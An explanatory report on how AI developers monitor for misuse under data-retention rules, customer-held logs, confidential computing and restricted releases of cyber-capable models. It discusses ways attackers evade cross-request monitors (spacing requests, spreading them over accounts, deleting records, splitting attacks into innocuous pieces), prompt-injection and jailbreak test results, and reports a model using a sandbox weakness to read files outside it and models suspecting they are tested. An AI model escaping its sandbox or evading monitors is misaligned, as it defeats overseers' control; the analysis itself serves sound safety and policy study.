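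The multiplication needs only a score for each request, so a developer could delete every prompt, keep the scores and still notice an account whose total was rising. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers. The best argument for keeping the text itself is that scores alone do not show that two conversations concerned the same target, unless the software also saved a description of it, and a developer cannot run an improved classifier on deleted text.

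Keeping text for only 30 days also limits what the monitor can detect. In the simple example, an attacker who sends one suspicious request every three days leaves only 10 in any 30-day window, so the probability never rises above 9%. An attacker who spreads 14 requests over 14 accounts is even harder to detect, unless the monitor can link the accounts.

### The rule of 9 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use. It put both in a new category for models whose abilities it thought created elevated risk if misused. The original terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models* required prompts and responses for these models to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform, with no ZDR option. Consumers were unaffected, because Anthropic already kept their chats. An organisation with ZDR could use the new models only if it turned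 on retention, which it could do in one workspace, a separate section of its account, while keeping ZDR in the others.

The effect was greatest on Amazon Bedrock. Until then, Amazon had kept customers' text inside its own systems and had not shared it with the developers of Claude or other models. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, that guarantee had got Bedrock through companies' legal and security reviews. To use Fable 5, customers had to choose a setting that let Amazon share their text with Anthropic. AWS warned that the data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that this left little reason to buy Claude through Amazon.

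The new setting went live at the same time as the models, without advance notice to customers' security teams. InfoQ reported that Amazon logged changes to the setting under a different source name from ordinary Bedrock activity. A company whose alarms covered only the usual source could miss an employee turning on data sharing. Three days after the launch, AWS withdrew both models at the request of Anthropic, which cited a US government export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock.

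Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention terms. Reuters reported this on 10 June, citing a Verge report based on unnamed sources. Microsoft was concerned about customer data and confidential information. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, the company told staff to use Microsoft's own alternatives. At the time, Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to its customers through Foundry.

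Anthropic had expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers". But in the same August risk report, which Axios quoted, it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". About a week later, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which runs such checks without giving OpenAI access to the text.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a comparable system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can leave the stored text in the customer's own cloud account. Until it was ready, eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1. By then Bedrock had also moved to its present terms, under which Amazon rather than Anthropic holds and reviews the text, according to HKU SPACE's repost of Amazon's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*.

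Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as a reversal, which is accurate for eligible customers but overstates the change for the rest. In December Anthropic still required 30-day retention for versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes the new system as a change in where customers keep the text, since they must still keep it for 30 days. Retention on Bedrock resumes for exempt customers when their exemption expires at the end of the year, though AWS plans to let them use their own storage.

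### The evidence for keeping text

Anthropic set out its case in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, reporting "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. This should concern even customers who care most about privacy, because a thief who logs in as a bank is also covered by the bank's ZDR contract. But the announcement does not give the number of cases or separate attacks that a check on one request would have caught from those that only stored text revealed.

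Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, to which the 30-day rule does not apply. The cases are good evidence that people misuse Claude, but weak evidence about how much misuse ZDR hides or how much greater the danger is with Mythos-class models. Anthropic could measure the value of retention without reading any ZDR customer's text. It could publish the share of confirmed misuse in ordinary accounts with 30-day logs that its check on single requests missed.

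OpenAI also said that it needs context over time to detect some risks. Its agreement with Anthropic on this carries some weight because it was competing for the customers Anthropic had annoyed, and could have told them that checking one request at a time was enough. OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic about whether the developer needed access to the text.

Anthropic's temporary exemption makes it harder to believe that stored text was "essential" for catching sophisticated attacks. If it was, the company accepted that it could miss such attacks on some of its strongest models for several months. It may have judged that eligible customers, many of them large regulated firms with their own security teams, were unlikely to be attackers. That is reasonable, but attackers could use credentials stolen from those firms.

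### Confidentiality, theft and court orders

The objections from customers are easier to verify, because they concern duties that firms already had. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and reported that many of them, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that kept their data. Some operate under rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not qualify. A firm that lets another company hold sensitive data must also notify its own customers and change contracts. InfoQ described similar work for firms using Bedrock and raised a harder problem for hospitals, which might have the contract that American health-privacy law requires with Amazon but not with Anthropic.

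The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not forbid keeping personal data for 30 days, but a company needs a lawful reason and must not keep the data longer than its purpose requires. Willing's claim that storing such data violates the GDPR is therefore too broad. A European bank would need to justify the storage and put the right contracts in place, and some firms may decide that the effort is not worth it.

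Retained prompts can also be stolen. A company that sends 10,000 prompts a day has about 300,000 in storage at any time under a 30-day rule. A thief who broke in once could take a month of prompts, whereas under ZDR the thief would get only those that passed through during the break-in. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read retained conversations, that only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that it records every access in a log that reviewers cannot change. Those controls mainly address misuse by employees. Customers can add their own encryption keys for further protection. InfoQ reports no theft of retained prompts in its account of the objections, so theft remains a risk rather than a known harm.

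Courts and governments can also demand stored text, as the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI showed. Farris worried in particular about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Moving the review from Anthropic to Amazon does not remove this concern, because Amazon is American too. The risk depends more on whether the text is stored at all than on which company stores it.

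## Safety checks on logs the customer holds

Most of the customers who resisted Anthropic's 30-day rule accepted that someone should look for misuse across many requests, which requires stored text. They objected to Anthropic holding and reading that text. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built systems in which the customer stores the text, the developer's software scans it, and the developer's staff see only an alert. OpenAI is also testing a service meant to hide text from its own staff while a model is processing it.

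These systems are for business customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's scheme does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Anthropic's June rule still applies to non-enterprise customers of its Mythos-class models, according to Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 and began rolling it out in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*. OpenAI still runs its existing checks on each interaction with a ZDR customer. The prompt and response then stay on infrastructure the customer controls, where OpenAI's software can look for patterns across related requests. If the software finds one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives a *safety signal*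 with only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act against the customer.

OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on its own machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys, but its software still has to decrypt the text to scan it. The announcement does not explain where the decryption happens, or what would stop an engineer who controls that machine from copying the text. OpenAI said it would cover such details in a technical white paper in September.

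A customer who disputes an alert can investigate it in its own systems and choose whether to send OpenAI anything in its defence. *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, in The Indian Express, noted that OpenAI had explained little else about how it would handle false alarms.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. The customer first sets up storage in its own cloud account, on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. When Claude answers a request, the system writes an encrypted record, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data, to that storage. The record may contain the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning, according to *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), an account of the beta documentation in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

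Software then scans a rolling window of these records for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that exceed what their users intended. It might catch a case like the one in Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent attacking about 50 organisations handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

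When the software finds a likely problem, it creates a Safety Case. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi lists its contents as a harm category, a status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team fetches the case, reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

The customer's staff may find it awkward to review suspicious transcripts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and Exame reports that the customer's employees cannot read the sealed records directly. A security team therefore needs either its own readable log, where it can look up the transcript numbers, or a tool from Anthropic that opens the sealed copy. Without either, it would know that transcript 4,071 was suspicious but not what was in it. Anthropic may have sealed the records partly to protect the model's reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own systems.

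Who runs the scan depends on where the customer buys Claude. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that Amazon operates the safeguards on Bedrock, and Google operates them for the version of Claude it manages. In both cases, the data never leave the cloud provider's environment. Anthropic operates the detection on its own platform.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic learns of an alert. In September Anthropic wrote that flags go directly to the customer, which readers could take to mean that Anthropic receives nothing. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, a November Bloomberg report by Metz, cites Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, as saying that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data. Abdullahi similarly reports that Anthropic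 receives "monitoring metadata". The later, more specific accounts are the better guide, so Anthropic knows that an alert fired but does not see the text behind it. Neither account lists the fields in the metadata.

The accounts also conflict on how long customers must keep the text. The Stack's *anthropics new mythos and fable models* reported in September that customers would store it "under their own retention policies". But the 30-day requirement for Fable and Mythos models remains in force, and Metz reports that it applies in the customer's own cloud. Customers can presumably keep the text for longer than 30 days, but not delete it sooner.

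Anthropic's documentation applies its two-year exception for flagged material "regardless of arrangement", which is hard to reconcile with the new system. Help Net Security reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has reached the customer's storage. Both could be true if Anthropic keeps a session only when its real-time classifier flags it before the transfer. A bank that chose EFS to keep Anthropic from holding its text would want its contract to rule out such retention.

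Customers can adopt customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately, so two firms that both "use EFS" may have quite different protection. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of these options, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer.

In *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of that model, Anthropic claimed that EFS gives "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". The comparison is fair only if privacy means privacy from Anthropic's employees. Apart from narrow exceptions, no copy survives the request under ordinary ZDR, whereas EFS leaves a copy for at least 30 days that a thief or a court could seek from the customer.

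### Confidential computing and remote attestation

When a company promises that its employees cannot read a text, it normally means that they don't have permission to. Encryption protects files on disk and messages on a network, but an ordinary processor has to work on readable data, so anyone who controls the machine's operating system can, with enough effort, copy that data from memory.

*Confidential computing* takes that ability away from whoever runs the machine. The processor sets aside an isolated region, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The operating system can start or stop a program inside the region but cannot see inside it. Large AI models also need graphics processors, so those chips must support the same protection. 0G (2026), a company that sells access to a network of AI machines, describes a design that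 combines Intel processors with Nvidia H100 or H200 chips in a protected mode.

From far away, a customer cannot tell a protected machine from an ordinary one that claims to be protected. *Remote attestation* addresses this with a signed statement from the chip about the software it is running. It works in six steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's signatures.
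2. When the protected environment starts, the chip computes a *hash* of the software loaded into it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software.
3. The software creates a pair of encryption keys inside the environment. It sends out the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the private key, which alone can decrypt it.
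4. The customer's program sends the machine a random number.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the hash, the public key and the random number.
6. The customer's program checks the signature, the random number and the hash. If all three are right, it encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it.

The chip's report can be written as:

report = Sign<sub>chip</sub>( hash(software), public key, random number )

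The signature shows that the report came from a genuine chip. The random number prevents an operator from replaying an old report from a machine that has since changed. Including the public key in the report prevents an operator from showing the customer a genuine report and then substituting its own key.

If the hardware is sound, the customer knows which program will receive the prompt, but not whether that program is harmless. If the approved software emailed every flagged prompt to the developer, the hash would still match and the signature would still be valid. Someone therefore has to read the code and confirm that the published hash belongs to it.

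Attestation could let an independent auditor do that job without seeing any customer's text. The auditor would examine the scanning program once, and each customer's computer could then check that the machine was running that exact program. But every update changes the program's hash, so the audit result would expire quickly. If the developer improved its misuse detector weekly, the auditor would have to examine 52 versions a year. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these tools can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. He also lists unsolved difficulties, including software updates, appeals, incidents and where the trusted part of the system ends.

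Customers must still trust several parties. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong forum post, names the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system. If the manufacturer's signing keys leaked, its guarantees would no longer hold, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips, especially with physical access to the machine. The customer also relies on the program that checks the report. If the developer supplies that program, a bad update could skip the check. Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems, according to the post, and its author thinks they bring real privacy benefits but fall short of end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. 0G's claim that unauthorised access is "physically impossible" overstates what the technology can do.

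The abuse monitor needs particular attention because its job is to send signals out of the protected environment. Suppose each signal gives one of eight categories and one of four severities. It then has 32 possible values and carries at most 5 bits of information, since 2⁵ = 32. A faulty or malicious program would need 1,000 signals to leak 5,000 bits, which is about 100 words of plain English. The actual number of categories may differ, and the timing of signals could carry a little more information. Still, a narrow signal limits leaks, provided that the environment closes every other way out.

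### Private Inference

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference on 25 November. The system uses confidential computing to protect prompts and responses while the model runs. OpenAI has grouped it under the name Private Intelligence with Private Safety Processing, which covers the text once it is stored.

IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the testers, the launch date or the price. The project's leader, named as Shekar in the Chinese report, said OpenAI was still acquiring the confidential-computing capacity it needed to expand.

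For Private Inference to work alongside safety checks, the misuse detector must also run inside a protected environment. Otherwise the text would have to leave protection to be scanned. OpenAI has not said which arrangement it uses. It is also unclear whether customers will be able to check the attestation reports themselves or will have to trust OpenAI that they are in order.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Inference (OpenAI) |
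|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Rollout since September | Public beta since 23 November | Closed test with a few companies |
| What is stored | Prompts and responses | Sealed records that may include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, for 30 days with Fable and Mythos | Nothing by design; it protects text during processing |
| Where | The customer's infrastructure; OpenAI's storage as a planned option | The customer's cloud account | Does not apply |
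| Whose keys | The customer's, in the planned OpenAI storage | The customer's, if it chooses that option | Not disclosed |
| What software reads the text | OpenAI's safety system | Anthropic's monitoring software, run by the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | The model; any safety software is undisclosed |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses | Not disclosed |
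| What the developer receives | Category and severity | An alert and metadata, without text | Not disclosed |
| Who decides what to do | OpenAI, with an appeal by the customer | The customer first, which reports back to Anthropic | Not disclosed |

### The customer as its own reviewer

It makes sense for Anthropic to let customers review their own alerts, because a human reviewer can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms, and the customer's staff know far more about what its employees are supposed to be doing. If someone using a bank's account starts asking for ways to break into the bank's own servers, the bank can check whether it hired someone to test its security that week, while Anthropic's reviewers would have to guess. Large firms also have staff who already watch for insider misconduct and have clearance to read privileged material.

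How well these checks work depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief has stolen the customer's credentials, the customer wants to stop the thief as much as Anthropic does. The customer will usually want to catch a rogue employee too. It is harder if the customer's AI agent has broken into another company's database, because the customer has to choose between reporting the incident and hiding an embarrassing liability. If the customer's managers ordered the misuse, the alerts go to the people responsible for it.

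Screening reduces that last risk, since both companies restrict these services to eligible customers. A systemically important bank is unlikely to be a front for a criminal gang. The risk grows as the companies extend the services to smaller firms, which they know less about.

Smaller firms may also struggle to review the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observed that the customer's security team is now responsible for them. It also described the more than 100 companies that advised Anthropic as a self-selected group of large buyers. Wells Fargo can assign people to read alerts at night, but a 20-person software company probably cannot.

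The customers who have spoken publicly are enthusiastic. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's head of information security, praised an arrangement in which the bank keeps its data and Anthropic runs the detection. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, said the balance between control and safety was critical to wider use of advanced AI in security-sensitive organisations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) quotes Zach Powers, the security chief of the healthcare company Abridge, who called OpenAI's level of partnership uncommon.

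These statements are good evidence that the designs satisfy large buyers' legal and contractual objections, but almost no evidence about whether the software catches attackers. Sharma spoke before the beta opened, and Powers was describing how OpenAI had treated his company. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated Anthropic's system in private testing, so they may know how often it raises false alarms.

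### Acting on an alert without the text

It is hard to act on a category and a severity alone. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers on such a system and serious misuse is under way at 10 of them. The detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other customers. It will flag 9 of the 10 real cases and about 20 of the other 990 customers, so about two thirds of the 29 alerts will be false.

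OpenAI's staff would see 29 alerts and could not tell the real cases from the false alarms, unless false alarms tended to have lower severity. Suspending everyone would cut off the 20 businesses with false alarms, some of which may have built their products on the model. OpenAI could ask each customer to explain instead. Suppose that thieves or rogue employees are behind 7 of the 9 real cases, and the customers themselves are behind the other 2. The 7 customers would find the problem and probably report it. The remaining 22 would reply that their use was legitimate, and OpenAI would have no text to show which 2 were lying.

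OpenAI says customers can choose to share material when they appeal, but a company facing suspension has a strong incentive to do so, which makes the choice less free than it sounds. A law firm may be unable to share the transcript that would clear it because that could breach its duty to a client. Relying on voluntary sharing therefore puts more pressure on honest firms with strict confidentiality duties than on a dishonest firm willing to invent an innocent transcript. OpenAI could not check an invented transcript against its own records because it keeps no transcripts.

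Anthropic's approach is more lenient toward both the innocent and the guilty, because the customer decides first how to respond. Exame notes that Anthropic's usage policies still apply, so Anthropic can presumably still cut off a customer. Its announcement of the system sets no deadline for a customer's report and does not describe what happens if the customer never sends one.

People outside the contract have the weakest position. Suppose an agent running in a customer's account damages a hospital's network. The hospital can complain to the developer, which has only a category, a severity and perhaps some metadata. The transcripts that would show what happened belong to the customer, which may be at fault. If the hospital takes six weeks to trace the attack, the customer may already have deleted the transcripts, since it only had to keep them for 30 days.

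### What the scan can miss

The customer controls the storage, so an administrator could delete records, revoke the software's access or withdraw the key. Sealing makes it hard to alter a record unnoticed but does not prevent deletion. The developer, or the cloud host, handles every request, so it could compare the number of requests it served with the number of records the scan found. Neither company has described such a check in its announcements, although other tests for missing or altered records exist.

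The sealed records do not include all text. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests through the Messages API, the main interface for conversations with Claude. As under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic may still store data from ineligible features, such as uploaded files or code execution. Anthropic has closed two of the larger gaps by blocking new batch jobs and sessions in its hosted agent service for workspaces under EFS. A customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs (answers in a fixed data format) on the Fable and Mythos models.

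The requirement also leaves out Anthropic's other models. A customer can still use Opus or Sonnet under what Anthropic now calls Legacy ZDR, which has no check across requests. All the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved these other models. The new safeguards concentrate on the models Anthropic considers most dangerous, so an attacker willing to use a slightly weaker model can avoid them.

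An attacker can also spread requests over time. Turow described "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that a scan lasts 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not given the length of its rolling window. The length matters a great deal for the attacker in the earlier example, who sends one suspicious request every three days. The 10 requests in a 30-day window raise the probability that the account belongs to an attacker to about 9%. A seven-day window contains at most three, which gives about 0.08%, so keeping text for 30 days is useful only if the software looks back over all of it.

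Separate logs also make it harder to detect misuse spread across several customers. Software that reads one bank's log can link 14 suspicious requests from 14 of the bank's accounts. If a thief instead sends one request through each of 14 companies, each log contains only one mildly suspicious request and is stored separately under its own keys. The developer could still combine scores or other metadata from all the logs without reading any text. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to catch, but does not explain in its announcement whether the system can connect accounts that belong to different customers. The June rule made such connections much easier by requiring every log to be kept at Anthropic.

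### What outsiders can check

Researchers, journalists and regulators see none of these records. They also can't judge the systems from the developers' announcements, which give no rate of false alarms or missed attacks and no count of alerts, appeals or suspended customers. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic argued it needs to store data "for a meaningful period of time" but never showed that this period had to be 30 days.

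Publishing some of these numbers would reveal little private information. OpenAI receives a category and a severity for each alert, and Anthropic receives an alert and metadata, so each could publish monthly totals by category without revealing any customer's name or text. Customers could add the share of alerts that their own reviewers dismissed. This measure would be imperfect, because a customer misusing the system would dismiss real alerts too, but among large banks it would give a reasonable idea of how often the software is wrong.

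With the developer's agreement, an outside auditor could measure missed attacks without reading anyone's logs. The auditor would open an ordinary customer account and run 100 scripted attacks, each spread over several harmless-looking sessions, against computers set up for the test. If the software caught 80, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from roughly 72% to 88%. The result would apply only to attacks like the scripted ones, and the auditor would have to keep the developer from knowing which account it was using.

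## Models released to selected users or run on the customer's own machines

Outsiders cannot read the logs that customers hold, but they can usually open an account and test the same model. They learn much less from testing in two situations. In a restricted release, the developer gives a more capable version only to users it has vetted. In a customer-run installation, the model runs on machines the developer may be unable to reach, with settings only the customer knows.

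### One model, two releases

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model answers, but Fable has extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes a small detector, called a probe, that checks the model's internal activity on every request. The probe passes anything related to cyberattacks to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Blocked cyber requests still go to the older Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, while blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5. Mythos relaxes these safeguards for vetted users only in their own field, so a biologist admitted for life-science work is still subject to the safeguards in other fields.

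Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs. It will not build *exploits*, which are working attacks that use a vulnerability.

OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. A small group of testers can use the full cyber functions.

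### Who gets in, and on what terms

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving a preview of Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. TechSpot put the number of organisations at about 150, but the total was probably higher, because Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an expansion to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries.

The US government has also influenced who gets access. After the June export-control directive, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations once the government approved. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at first, and said it was working with the government to give access to others in the US and abroad.

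Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, opened Mythos to applications from security teams under a three-tier programme. A Korean forum summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), describes the tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers may apply. Red Team Access is for testers who attack systems with the owner's permission, and only organisations can get it. Specialized Access is the highest tier. Each higher tier removes more blocks and adds identity checks and security requirements.

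Members must accept data retention, though eligible ZDR customers get the same temporary exemption. Defense Access members must also adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. An API key is a string of characters that a thief can copy, so the rule addresses the stolen credentials that Anthropic found among its business customers.

The members are more varied than the phrase "critical software" suggests. Interact Software, which makes staff intranets, announced in *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) that it had joined the Defense Access tier. invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that signageOS, which manages more than 180,000 digital screens, is also a member. Both have a reasonable claim to access because many other organisations depend on their software.

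The restriction applies to direct use of Mythos. Any Claude Enterprise customer, including those outside the programme, can use the model indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs.

OpenAI has disclosed less about its testers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers protected critical infrastructure and included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, but the company declined to name them. OpenAI planned to watch how Astra performed with this group before admitting more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes a separate tier, Daybreak Red, whose partners get models specially trained to find unknown flaws and develop exploits.

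OpenAI also monitors Astra itself. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), software checks all external use in which the model operates tools, looking for actions that go beyond what the user authorised. If the software stops a task in ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, it may ask the user to review the action. If it stops a task running through the API, the task ends without a review request.

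### What a test of the public version misses

A researcher who tries to measure how well the model behind Fable 5.1 can attack a web browser will measure Opus 4.8 instead, because a classifier blocks her request to Fable and Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic draws the same conclusion in its card and reports no cyber scores for Fable 5.1. It tested Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off.

One of those tests asked the model to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131. The test environment lacked some of Firefox's normal defences, so an attacker could expect a lower success rate against a real user. The gap between the models still shows that the weaker ones available to the public are a poor guide to the capabilities a vetted user can get.

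The two versions score much closer together on tasks where the safeguards rarely intervene. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. A public tester could therefore learn a good deal about how Mythos handles ordinary scientific computing by testing Fable.

In some tests the public version looks worse than the restricted one. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or a file. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, 200 times each, without its filters for such attacks. The attacker succeeded in about 57% of attempts, but every success was against Opus 4.8, which had taken over about 64% of the requests. The overall result is a weighted average of the two models:

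overall success rate = (share handed over × success against Opus 4.8) + (share kept × success against Fable)

None of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself led to a successful attack, so attacks on Opus 4.8 must have worked about 89% of the time (0.57 / 0.64). The 57% figure is not the success rate of either model. None of these figures can be used for Mythos, because without the classifier it would have to handle the attacks that Fable handed over, and those may have been the hardest.

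Anthropic found a similar effect when it tested *alignment*, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Fable 5.1 with its stand-ins scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the stand-ins, which are older models, answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

OpenAI's published results have the same limitation. The company notes that its cyber results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". Its tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, are run on the model without the classifiers that protect the service. An Astra subscriber uses neither version. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more for accounts it considers higher risk, so a researcher who spends a week sending attack prompts might be put in that group and test a version that few ordinary users use.

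The public version also changes over time. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, released two months earlier. A September measurement of how often Fable refuses security work was therefore out of date by November.

The changelog in the June *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions safeguards on requests about building frontier language models. According to a commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card*, the card originally said that these safeguards would limit Claude's effectiveness and "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic had changed how the safeguards behaved by 11 June, two days after the launch. A forum comment is weak evidence for the exact wording, but if the quotation is accurate, someone who tested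 Fable on AI research in those two days could have unknowingly measured a deliberately weakened model.

Even a test of the right version of a model may not predict how the model behaves in use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

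### Who has tested the restricted versions

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had 10 business days of access, including to the model's visible reasoning, and ran a few tasks. Its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably more capable than any public model, but probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

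METR was assessing the automation of AI research, whereas Anthropic restricts Mythos because of its cyber and biology skills. In the card's chapter on cyber risk, Anthropic itself ran the capability tests of Mythos 5.1, and the outside testers attacked Fable's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on these attacks and made more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts. Neither got a working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, Trajectory Labs' testers split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and had a weaker model assemble or complete it.

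That is useful evidence of how hard it is to get around Fable's safeguards, but it doesn't show much about what Mythos would do for a vetted user or for someone who had stolen that user's login.

Outside scrutiny of the next version was broader. Help Net Security reports that METR, Frontier Design and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. OpenAI worked with the security company Gray Swan on prompt-injection tests of Astra.

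Independent testers have found problems that the developer missed. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside the sandbox. When the partner investigated, it found that Fable 5 had used the same weakness. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but wrote that its own tests had not caught it.

Anthropic's partners made two other observations that it did not describe, because doing so required a third party's approval. Anthropic considered both less worrying than the sandbox incident. Readers have to accept that judgment, since the people who could contradict it may not be free to publish.

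### What restriction prevents and what it costs

The case for restricting release is that software takes time to fix. In one test, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Many organisations take days or weeks to install an update, and an attacker with the same tool could use that time to break into machines that haven't been updated.

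The defenders' own results support this argument, because a tool that finds flaws faster than people can fix them is safer in fewer hands, at least until the repairs catch up. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some participants in the pilot reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one analyst had used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, work that used to take a larger team months. Participants reported these figures themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many of the flaws were serious or how many are now fixed. The company expects checking and repair, which still need people, to become the bottleneck.

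Restricting access also hurts defenders who are not admitted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. A volunteer who maintains a small program used by thousands of companies needs these tools as much as a bank does. Letting individuals apply for Defense Access helps if the volunteer has heard of the programme and passes the checks.

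The cost to testing can be put in numbers. Suppose that each tester independently has a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault. The chance that at least one of *n* testers notices it is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each tester independently has a 1% chance of finding a fault in a model, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 10% with 10 testers and 95% with 300. Professional testers are likely to do much better than 1% each. The partner organisations may do worse, even though there are more of them, because they use Mythos to look for faults in their own software rather than in Mythos itself.

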